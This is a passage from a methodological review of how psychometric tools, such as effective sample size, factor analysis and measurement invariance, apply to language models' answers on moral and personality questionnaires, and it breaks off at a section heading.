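Separate models, especially those from different developers, are the strongest candidates to count as respondents when the claim is about language models in general, but they are also the scarcest.

### Effective sample size

Suppose several models each answer *m* times, with a correlation of *ρ* between any two answers from the same model and no correlation between answers from different models. Then *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between models rather than between runs of one model.

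*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation for yes/no answers, and the same steps work for ratings with variance *σ*². The variance of one model's average is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each of size *ρσ*², divided by *m*²:

[*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *m*² = (*σ*²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

Independent answers would have given *σ*²/*m*. The correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the total number of answers *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would fix the average equally well:

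*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If 20 models each answer 50 times, and the correlation *ρ* between answers from the same model is 0.9, the thousand answers are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.9), or about 22 independent respondents. A standard error computed for a thousand respondents would be too small by a factor of 6.7. One run per model would be equivalent to 20 respondents, so the other 980 runs add the equivalent of about two, while one more model would add about one.

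If the models differed little and each model's answers varied a lot, repeated answers would add more information. With *ρ* = 0.1, the same thousand answers give as much information as about 169 respondents.

In real data, *ρ* can be very high. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models about 225 vignettes that offer a choice between two defensible actions, one more traditional and one more secular or more supportive of personal freedom. Each model answered each vignette 30 or 50 times at a temperature of 0. Here *ρ* is the correlation between repeated answers to the same vignette, and its median was 0.985. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but its effective sample size was only 214 to 296, or roughly one answer per vignette. Didenko and colleagues therefore averaged the repeated answers to each vignette and treated the vignette as the unit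 of analysis.

Two of the models, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers on all 214 vignettes with usable responses, so the study seems to have tested only nineteen models under twenty names.

### How much do different models repeat one another?

The figure of 22 respondents assumes that answers from different models are uncorrelated, which is doubtful. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on a thousand pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

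The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Putting this into the formula, with models in place of runs, gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On 51 pairs, all nine models were wrong together, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Human labels were closer to independent, though not fully so. Kohli estimates that, across three datasets, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

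If the twenty models in the worked example were also correlated at 0.39, they would count as between two and three respondents instead of 22.

The overlap appears in more than one task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Free text seems to have the same problem. Kohli cites work by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, who found very similar answers to open-ended requests within and across model families.

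Choosing models from different companies makes their errors somewhat less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a new prompt helped less than adding a new family. Kohli found a smaller gap, about 0.44 versus 0.39, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies.

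Better models may give more similar answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, as did models with shared characteristics. It also found two models, from Google and the company Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although there was no publicly stated connection between them.

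None of these studies used moral vignettes, and their method would be hard to apply to vignettes. Models can agree because they share mistakes or because they share a grasp of the facts. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models' votes are equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations, but its calculation treats every package as equally likely to be relevant. Five models that all correctly picked out the same few packages would also have looked dependent. Moral vignettes have no answer key that could distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct judgments. If twenty models condemn a man for whipping his pony, they may have learned from the same text, or the act may be cruel enough for any competent judge to condemn it.

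A bias that all the models share is even harder to detect, because it produces no variation between them. Such a bias belongs in a description of today's chatbots, but it could mislead a researcher who wants to generalize to any system that learns from human writing, because it may result from how companies happen to train models now.

### The vignettes are a sample too

Researchers test a few dozen vignettes and then draw conclusions about harm or impurity in general, a problem that even a perfect sample of models would not solve. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this kind of mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

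*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment behind it. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter draws a list of each, tests many people and finds that they do significantly better with the nouns. Another draws different lists and finds that people do significantly better with the verbs. Both results would hold up with new participants because each is true of its own lists, but neither is true of nouns and verbs in general.

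Ball and colleagues found the same problem when they asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list of twenty. It was right 48% of the time when the words were "mango" and "peach", but only 30% of the time when they were "airedale" and "aspidistra". With 500 trials, the usual margin of error for the 48% figure is about four points. That margin covers only chance differences among mango-and-peach lists, so the uncertainty about how well GPT-4 counts in general is at least that large.

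Scores on value tests also depend on the choice of items. On average, the twenty models in *GYROval* chose the secular or freedom-supporting option 76% of the time in vignettes about family and 55% of the time in vignettes about science. That option was nearly always printed second, so a preference for second options may have affected both figures, but it is less likely to explain the gap between them.

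Suppose a model rates the wrongness of ten vignettes about cruelty and ten about impurity, and the vignettes' average ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points within each type. The standard error of the difference between the two types is then 2 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.9. A one-point difference could easily come from the choice of vignettes, however many times each one is run. A researcher who ran each vignette a thousand times and treated the 20,000 answers as independent would report a standard error of about 0.03 and a highly significant result.

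The remedy is a statistical model that treats both the respondents and the vignettes as samples:

rating = overall mean + effect of the type of act + respondent's tendency + vignette's tendency + remaining error.

The tendencies are random effects, which means the researcher assumes that they come from wider populations of respondents and vignettes, and estimates how much they vary in each. The standard error for the type of act then allows for the chance that other vignettes or respondents would have given a different result. If the effect itself differs between respondents, for instance if some models condemn impurity much more than others, the equation needs another term for that variation.

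Another approach is the cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws vignettes at random from the original set, with replacement, keeps all the answers to each one together, and recomputes the result. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the result depends on the choice of vignettes. Didenko and colleagues did this 2,000 times with the same models throughout, so their intervals cover uncertainty about the vignettes but not about the models.

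Neither method can make up for having very few models. Lin warns that common corrections for clustered data can understate uncertainty with fewer than about twenty clusters, and that results from fewer than five models are essentially descriptive. Generalising over vignettes is often wiser, since they are easier to collect. A study with four models and three hundred vignettes can support firm conclusions about how those four models judge acts of that kind. But the vignettes must come from a defined pool, and random effects will not correct for a pool that contains only sensational cases.

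### Differences between people and the workings of one person

Most findings about human morality describe differences between people, and a pattern found across people need not hold within any one person. For example, people who type faster make fewer mistakes because they are more skilled, but any one of them makes more mistakes when speeding up.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar generalized this point in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004). He argued that variation between people matches variation within a person only if everyone follows the same statistical process and that process does not change over time. People differ, and they also learn and age, so psychologists cannot assume that the two match. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden had reached a related conclusion in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), that a latent variable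 can explain why people's answers differ without producing any one person's answers.

The same limit applies to the moral foundations. People who care more than others about loyalty also tend to care more about authority, but this doesn't show that the two concerns rise and fall together in one person from week to week. If a language model counts as an individual, its runs are more like repeated measurements of one person, and the pattern across people gives no reason to expect any particular structure in them. A factor analysis of runs that fails to find the foundations is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks them. Even the comparison with one person is loose, because a person's answers change with moods and events, while a model's runs differ only because its tokens are chosen at random.

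The claim that a model judges by harm means that the same model's judgments change when the harm changes. A correlation across twenty models would not test this, since it could arise because some models rate everything higher than others. The researcher needs to have one model judge many acts that differ in their amount of harm. This is easier with models than with people, who get tired and remember the previous version of a story.

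### Is a model an individual or a population?

A model can reasonably be treated as an individual because it has one set of internal parameters and one training history, and it tends to repeat itself. Lin compares a model that answers forty prompts in one session to a participant who reads forty sentences, who provides forty observations but still counts as one participant.

The case for treating the answers as coming from many respondents is that the training text has a vast number of authors and that a prompt can easily bring out different characters. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, regards the model as a substrate and the characters it simulates as the proper objects of study. On this view, "language models cannot do this" means only that nobody has yet found a simulated character who can. Milička would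 cautiously apply methods from human research to the characters, but would never treat the model itself as a person. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, took a more statistical view, setting fairly high temperatures and treating the spread of a model's answers as akin to the spread of opinion in a human population.

Temperature is also the main problem with that analogy. Lowering it can turn a 73% majority for "wrong" into near-unanimity. If the runs are a population, changing one software setting has removed nearly all of its dissenters. The individual view has trouble with personas, since a one-line description can give the same model different political views. Milička's view can account for this, because it treats each persona as a different character. But then whoever writes the prompts decides how many respondents there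 are, and all of the characters share the model's distortions.

Lin concludes that a model is neither an individual nor a population, so researchers must justify their statistical assumptions in each study. In practice, the claim a study makes can often determine what researchers should sample. If they want to know how a company's chatbot judges its users' problems, they can treat that chatbot, with its usual settings, as the one individual of interest, and sample problems and wordings. They need a sample of models if they are writing about "language models" in general.

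### Models give a narrow range of answers

Almeida and colleagues compared GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 with people in eight moral and legal studies, usually with 100 runs per model. One study used a well-known story about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring about its effect on the environment. When the programme harms the environment, 82% of people say he harmed it intentionally, but when it helps, only 23% say he helped intentionally. In both cases, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 gave the majority's answer in every run.

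The models' ratings of the chairman's blame also varied less than people's, with an average standard deviation of 0.30 against 1.32. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the average standard deviation per item was 0.74 for Claude, 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for Llama, against 1.23 for people. But Gemini's answers varied more than people's, at 1.59, and in a study of rule-breaking the models' answers did not vary less than people's on average.

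Earlier work called this narrowness the "correct answer" effect because the models answered contested questions as uniformly as people answer 2 + 2. But Almeida and colleagues compared repeated answers from one model with single answers from many people. A person who answered the same question a hundred times would probably show little variation too. Their result is better evidence against treating repeated runs as separate respondents than of a defect in the models.

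Those models are now old, but newer ones also repeat themselves. At a temperature of 0, where repetition is expected, the typical model in *GYROval* made the same choice in about 99.5% of runs. Zhang and Martinez provide stronger evidence because they used a temperature of 0.7 and included recent open models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. They still found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated judgments of the same item.

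A narrow range of answers distorts the statistics that psychologists usually report. They often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, and call a result of 0.8 a large effect. A one-point difference in blame is an effect of about 0.8 with the human standard deviation of 1.32, but 3.3 with the models' 0.30. In the chairman study, the models' effects ranged from 1.58 to 11.06. The required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a psychologist who planned a human study from the models' answers would recruit about one nineteenth of the people needed.

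Internal consistency also falls when answers hardly vary, because the items have little variation in common. In a study of consent, three questions had a reliability of 0.74 among people but only 0.23 in Llama's answers. Almeida and colleagues attribute the low figure to the uniformity of Llama's answers.

When answers vary this little and are this easy to collect in large numbers, almost any difference between two prompts can become statistically significant. That may help explain a result Hullman and colleagues report from a comparison of simulated and human participants in 156 experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

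## Do model answers show the factor structure found in people?

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire averages six answers into a score for care. This makes sense only if the six items have something in common that they don't share with, say, the loyalty items. Psychologists check this with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many items by a few latent variables, called factors. If language models' answers have the same factors as people's, the scores might mean something similar. Otherwise, the average of the six care items may not measure anything in particular.

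### The common factor model

The common factor model describes a respondent's answers as

x = τ + Λη + ε.

Here x contains a respondent's answers, and τ contains the average answers across respondents. The vector η contains the respondent's positions on the factors, such as care and loyalty. The table of loadings, Λ, shows how strongly each answer depends on each factor. The term ε contains the part of each answer that is specific to that item, including chance. The factor model assumes that these parts are unrelated across items, so two items can correlate only through the factors.

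Suppose a questionnaire has two care items and two loyalty items, and the care and loyalty factors correlate at 0.3. The predicted correlation between two items on the same factor is the product of their loadings. For two items on different factors, that product is multiplied by 0.3.

| Item | Loading on care | Loading on loyalty | *r* with Care 1 | *r* with Care 2 | *r* with Loyalty 1 | *r* with Loyalty 2 |
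|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Care 1 | 0.8 | 0 | – | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Care 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.56 | – | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Loyalty 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.17 | – | 0.48 |
| Loyalty 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.48 | – |

Researchers look for this block pattern, in which items correlate strongly within a factor and weakly across factors. A reverse-keyed care item, such as "Other people's suffering is none of my business", would load negatively. With a loading of −0.7, it would correlate at −0.56 with Care 1. Researchers normally reverse the scores of such items before averaging.

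Exploratory factor analysis estimates every loading and shows which items group together. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher fixes the structure in advance, including the four zeros in the table, and tests how well it reproduces the observed correlations. The example has six correlations to explain and only five unknowns (four loadings and the correlation between the factors), so the structure can fail to fit the data.

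Three measures of fit are common. The SRMR is roughly the typical gap between the observed and predicted correlations, and researchers usually want it to be at most 0.08. The other two start from χ², a measure of total misfit, and the degrees of freedom *df*, the number of observed quantities minus the number of unknowns:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − *df*) / (*df* × (*N* − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − *df*) / (χ²₀ − *df*₀)

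*N* is the number of respondents, and the subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which no items are correlated. A CFI of 0.75 therefore means that the factors remove three quarters of the baseline's misfit. Common cutoffs for good fit are a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06.

None of this works for an item that every respondent answers identically, because its correlations with other items are undefined. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations, and for such an item both the covariance and the item's standard deviation are zero, which gives 0/0.

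### Two personality questionnaires, 365 people and three GPT models

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024), Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and to three GPT models. The HEXACO-60 has 60 items on six traits, including honesty-humility and extraversion. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale has 42 items on four traits, including sadistic cruelty. Each run presented both questionnaires in one prompt, at a temperature drawn at random between 0 and 1. After discarding invalid answers, the researchers kept 399 runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 of GPT-4 and 401 of GPT-4 Turbo.

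GPT-4 Turbo had to be left out of the factor analysis because its answers to some items in both questionnaires never varied. It answered every sadistic cruelty item with "not at all like me" in all 401 runs. On the dark traits, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a preliminary check of whether the items share enough variance to form factors. People could therefore be compared with these two models only on the HEXACO-60.

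The expected six factors fitted the human answers only moderately (SRMR = 0.08, RMSEA = 0.07, CFI = 0.75). For GPT-3.5, the analysis gave an improper solution, with impossible correlations above 1 between factors. For GPT-4, it did not converge.

Peereboom and colleagues then ran exploratory factor analyses. People's answers formed seven factors, which mostly grouped the items as the theory predicts. In both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, even though the researchers had already flipped the scores on those items. Two small factors in GPT-4's answers did group related items. The researchers repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures, with 401 new runs at each, and found no sensible structure there either.

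A researcher who looked only at the scale scores would have missed this failure in GPT-4. In people, honesty-humility correlated negatively with all four dark traits, at −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were weaker but also negative, at −0.22 to −0.24, which could have been taken as evidence of validity. GPT-3.5's were all positive, at 0.40 or 0.41. Correlations this similar look more like the effect of one tendency across all the answers than of four separate traits.

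### Agreeing with opposite statements

A factor made up of reverse-keyed items suggests that the direction of the wording affects a model's answers more than the content does. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 often agreed with contradictory items, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". This is a sign of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

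To measure this tendency to agree, they flipped the answers to reverse-keyed items and subtracted their average from the average for the other items. The result should be near 0 for a respondent who answers by content, and it would be 4 for a program that always gives the top rating on a five-point scale. Among about a million people who took the 50-item test online, the average was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people but within the human range, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5.

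Sühr and colleagues also gave the models a 60-item questionnaire. Without personas, most answers did not vary even at higher temperatures, so the researchers used 100 short personas, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. With these personas, GPT-4's scales had an average Cronbach's α, the usual measure of internal consistency, of at least 0.90, compared with 0.87 for people. But α depends mainly on the number of items and their average correlation, so it can be high even when the items have the wrong factor structure.

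That seems to have happened here. When Sühr and colleagues divided each trait into its three intended subscales, the CFI rose from 0.79 to 0.90 for people. For GPT-4, it fell from 0.78 to 0.55 when the model could see its earlier answers, and from 0.74 to 0.50 when it could not. Adding a factor for acquiescence made the fit for people acceptable or very nearly so, but the analysis did not converge for any language model.

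Both studies used personality tests on models from 2023 and early 2024. They are not direct evidence about moral questionnaires or about current models.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested a much larger group of 56 models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. They gave the models a 300-item personality inventory and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For each respondent, they separately averaged the answers to forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things", and reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool", without flipping any scores. Across the five traits, the correlation between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models.

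A small measurement model explains why the sign matters. Let *θ* be a respondent's trait, *b* a bias towards high or low ratings, and *m* the midpoint of the scale. The expected averages are then

forward-keyed items: *θ* + *b*

reverse-keyed items: 2*m* − *θ* + *b*.

As with Huang's reversed questions, only the trait changes sign. If trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance of the averages is the variance of *b* minus the variance of *θ*. A positive correlation then means respondents differ more in bias than in the trait. Meyer and colleagues estimate that bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models on these five traits, but 9–16% of the differences between people.

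Five of the models gave the same number for every item. Without them, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74. Reverse-keyed items without negations gave almost the same result, so trouble with words like "not" does not explain the correlations.

Some models lean towards high ratings and others towards low ones, so acquiescence alone does not explain the bias. The bias averaged 0.23 in the ten proprietary models and 0.48 in the open models, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

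These percentages describe differences between models, so they could be high even if every model had the same firm personality and only the bias varied. But after Meyer and colleagues separated out the bias, the models clustered near the middle of the scale on each trait, so there was little sign of a firm shared personality either.

The bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. The models' α was 0.85 to 0.96 on those with few or no reverse-keyed items, but on balanced ones the average correlation between items fell to about zero and α became negative. The same problem could affect the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores all thirty of its items in the same direction. A model that tended to give high ratings would appear to endorse all five foundations, and a group of models that differed only in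 this bias would produce scores with very high internal consistency.

### Moral questionnaires are mostly untested

Few studies seem to have run factor analyses on language models' answers to moral questionnaires. Researchers usually group the items by the human scoring key, as Abdulhai and colleagues did. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reports on four models that answered the 36-item revision 100 times in each of eight languages, and it also averages the items for each foundation. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports foundation scores too, for models playing many personas. Answers given under many personas could vary enough for a factor analysis.

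Wasson and colleagues state that models' answers do not match the theoretical factor structures. They cite three studies: the personality studies by Peereboom and colleagues and by Sühr and colleagues, and a 2025 study of the ethical reasoning of six models. Even simpler checks, such as reliability statistics, are uncommon. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring the values of language models and found these statistics for only three.

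So it remains largely unknown whether care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity are separate factors in models' answers.

### Results that favour human tests

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion using the same kind of 300-item inventory as Meyer and colleagues. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4o and models from the PaLM, Llama 2 and Mistral families. Each model completed the inventory under 1,250 prompts, which combined one of 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes") with one of five instructions and one of five answer formats. The researchers treated each combination as a respondent.

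The models also completed a shorter personality inventory. For GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model, scores for the same trait on the two inventories correlated at 0.90 on average. Other predicted relations held too. In the larger models, for example, profiles that scored high on agreeableness scored low on aggression. A general bias towards high ratings is unlikely to explain all of these results, because it largely cancels out in the longer inventory's trait scores, which combine nearly equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items.

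The traits were less distinct than the figure of 0.90 suggests. For GPT-4o, correlations between different traits averaged about 0.42, ignoring their sign, which is 0.48 lower than that figure. Models without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, showed almost no agreement between the two inventories. Serapio-García and colleagues report only an exploratory analysis of factor structure. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the longer inventory or the PaLM models might account for the better results.

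These findings are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues, who compared the default answers of different models, because a model may have little personality when it isn't given a character and still portray fifty characters coherently. In their review, Ye and colleagues accept the evidence for this "synthetic personality" but note that, unlike a human disposition, it varies with the persona and is easy to change through the prompt.

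Models' answers can also have a factor structure that was not taken from research on people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about behaviours such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras weighted the repeated answers so that each model counted as one respondent, and found five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These factors appeared in both halves of the data with nearly identical loadings (a similarity of at least 0.957, where 1 is identical), and did not correspond to the human Big Five traits.

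However, the factor model fit poorly in a confirmatory analysis (CFI = 0.53). When the language models chose between actions in short scenarios about the same behaviours, their ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the rating items. The factors may therefore be specific to rating scales.

Researchers can avoid rating scales by inferring a model's values from its free text, but this may not measure the same thing as the scales do. Didenko and colleagues cite a study called STONIC in which models answered a values questionnaire and also completed descriptions of situations in their own words. Within a model, the two methods' rankings of values had a median correlation of only 0.04.

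### How much can a factor structure prove?

A failed factor analysis does not show that a model lacks the attribute. GPT-4 Turbo rejected every sadistic statement with complete consistency, which made the analysis impossible. A model that always condemned cruelty because of the harm it does would cause the same problem.

The choice of respondent may also be a problem. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not work if a model is more like an individual than a population. Format is a less convincing explanation for the bias that Meyer and colleagues found, because the items became less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items rose in all ten combinations of prompt context, answer method and option order that they tried.

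When model answers do show the human factor structure, memorised items are one possible explanation. Peereboom and colleagues chose the dark-traits scale partly because it appeared after the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended. The models did worse on it than on the older HEXACO-60, as one would expect if memorisation helps. But the dark-traits items are much more unpleasant, which could have pushed the answers towards the lowest ratings and left little variation.

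Even without memorisation, a model can get part of the structure from the text of the items. *semanticfa* (2026) describes a method that compares the meanings of items without using any respondents. For a 50-item personality test, the similarity of two items' texts correlated at 0.46 with how closely 874,434 people's answers to them correlated. The method treated opposite items on the same trait as unrelated rather than opposed, and one of its factors grouped reverse-keyed items from several traits, much like the first factor in the GPT models' answers. *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales* (2026) recommends rewording reverse-keyed items before such an analysis, since programs that represent text as numbers may separate items by negation instead of by trait. A chatbot is more sophisticated than these programs, but it could reproduce some human correlations in the same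 way.

Personas are another possible source of the human factor structure. If a prompt describes a conservative churchgoer, a model may have learned that such people tend to value loyalty, authority and sanctity together. Its answers could then show the human factors regardless of how its own judgments are structured.

Producing human-like correlations does not require a language model. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 47 chatbot-style models answer a 68-item workplace survey as 100 real employees, using eleven facts about each person. They scored the simulated data for similarity to human data, including the correlations between items. The best model scored 0.813, while a statistical procedure fitted only to other employees' answers scored 0.824. The score is too coarse to rank the best models against people, since a second sample of 100 real employees scored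 below those models. Newer models were not generally better, and in five of ten product lines the latest release did clearly worse than an earlier one.

A recovered moral structure would be more convincing if the items were newly written, half of them were reverse-keyed, and the structure appeared across models without personas. Contreras's study comes close to this design, but its items are about how chatbots behave rather than right and wrong.

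### Rankings and trade-offs

Researchers can also test one model's judgments for a coherent structure without comparing many respondents. Wasson and colleagues did this in their November 2026 test of whether models rank moral violations consistently.

Seven kinds of violation form 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible patterns of choices. Only 5,040 of these (0.24%) correspond to a ranking. A model that chose at random within each pair would almost never pass, so the 36 of 60 sets of choices that met the lenient criterion are evidence of some kind of order.

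The ranking may not reflect moral priorities, though. When Wasson and colleagues swapped which violation came first in each pair, the ranking, or the pattern of choices when they formed no ranking, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the ranking almost completely reversed. A preference for the first option could cause this. If the prompts always list the principles in the same sequence, a model that always chooses the first option will produce a perfect ranking, and swapping the options will reverse it.

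Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might hold several rankings and draw one of them for each choice, as one might expect if it reflects the views of many writers. For any three violations *x*, *y* and *z*, this requires

*P*(*x* over *y*) + *P*(*y* over *z*) − *P*(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1.

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 would fit a single ranking under the lenient criterion, but they break this rule because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. Only 13 of the 60 sets were compatible with a mixture of rankings. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that a model's choices combine many people's coherent moral views.

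Even a model that consistently ranked physical harm first might be responding to general severity and not to harm in particular, because people had rated the physical harm as more severe than the disloyalty in every set of vignettes.

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used a Q-sort, in which respondents sort statements by priority into columns that each hold a fixed number of statements. Only eight of the 140 moral statements could go in the top column, so a respondent could not agree with everything. The factor analysis then groups respondents with similar rankings instead of items with similar answers.

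A single Q-sort describes one respondent's priorities, so to compare models with people, Zheng and colleagues had each of twelve models complete ten sorts at each of two temperatures. They found three groups among their 35 human participants and named the groups' viewpoints Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. The sorts from two Qwen models at both temperatures, and from Gemini 3 Flash at a temperature of 0, varied too little for the analysis. For the rest, one measure of similarity to the human structure ranged from 0.04 to 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match.

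These low figures are hard to interpret because each model's structure comes from differences between its ten sorts, which may be mostly chance, while the human structure consists of three viewpoints. A more direct comparison correlated each model's average ranking with the closest human viewpoint. The median correlation was 0.14 and the maximum was 0.33.

Q-sort results also depend on wording. When Zheng and colleagues rephrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its average rankings under the different phrasings was only 0.10 at a temperature of 0 and 0.30 at 0.7. Even a close match to a human viewpoint could therefore have resulted from the particular instructions used.

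## Can a model's moral score be compared with a person's?

Suppose a model averages 3.8 on the six care items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, while a sample of Americans averages 3.0. A researcher might report that the model scores higher on care than the average American. That is true of the ratings, but readers will take it to mean that the model is more concerned with care. That conclusion follows only if a person and a model with equal concern would tend to give the same ratings, a condition called measurement invariance.

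Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993:

*P*(answers | level of the attribute, group) = *P*(answers | level of the attribute).

Once we know how much of the measured attribute a respondent has, learning whether it is a person or a model should not change our prediction of its answers.

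### What has to be equal

For a single item, the factor model is

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*,

where *η* is the respondent's level of the attribute, *λ* is the item's loading and *ε* is noise. The intercept *τ* is the expected answer when *η* is zero. Psychologists distinguish levels of invariance by how much of this equation is the same in both groups.

| Level | What is equal in both groups | What researchers can compare |
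|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | The general structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relations, such as how strongly concern for care predicts giving to charity |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Averages |

Questionnaire answers usually come in steps, such as "slightly agree" and "moderately agree". For such answers, researchers can use thresholds instead of intercepts. Thresholds are the points on an underlying scale at which a respondent moves from one step to the next. Equal loadings are necessary for comparing the average scores of people and models, but they are not sufficient. Lin also requires equal intercepts or thresholds, and regards thresholds as the usual standard for models.

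Researchers test the levels in order, first fitting the factor model to both groups at once, then forcing the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts. If a step makes the fit much worse, the groups differ in whatever that step made equal. When samples are large, a significance test can reject invariance over trivial differences. Chen therefore proposed in 2007 that the CFI should change by no more than 0.01 at each step and the RMSEA by no more than 0.015, according to Bratt's *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025).

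### A difference of 0.8 points with no difference in concern

Suppose that people and models have the same average concern for care. Set this average to zero and measure concern in human standard deviations. Each care item has a loading of 0.7 in both groups, but the models tend to agree with whatever they read, so their intercepts are 0.8 points higher:

people: 3.0 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.0

models: 3.8 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.8.

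The whole difference is an artefact. More items or more runs would not remove it, because every answer contains the same 0.8 points.

The standard test for scalar invariance would not detect a uniform tendency to agree either. If every item has a loading of 0.7, raising every intercept by 0.8 has the same effect on the answers as raising the models' concern by 0.8/0.7, or 1.14 standard deviations. The test would indicate that the groups have equal intercepts and that the models care more. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is vulnerable to this problem because agreement raises the score on all of its items.

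Reverse-keyed items help with both problems. If half the items are reverse-keyed, the models' tendency to agree raises their scores on the forward-keyed items to 3.8 and lowers their scores on the reverse-keyed items, after reverse-scoring, to 2.2. The average is 3.0, the same as for people. People don't show this gap between the two kinds of item, so the scalar test would also fail, which would alert the researcher to the bias.

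Meyer and colleagues measured a bias that was smaller on average and could make a model seem to care either more or less than people do. They found that they could create a model's apparent profile by choosing which items to include.

Balanced keying cannot correct for unequal loadings. Suppose the biases cancel out, but the loadings are 0.7 for people and 0.3 for models, so each standard deviation of concern adds 0.7 points to a person's score and 0.3 to a model's. If average concern gives a score of 3.0 for both, a person one standard deviation above average scores 3.7, while a model two standard deviations above average scores only 3.0 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6.

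A humanlike average on a balanced scale also does not show that a model has the attribute. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages on one personality inventory lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. A program that gave the same answer to every item of a balanced scale would score 3.0, which is within that range. So a study could easily find "no significant difference" between models and people even if they shared no trait.

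### One item, in people and in GPT-4

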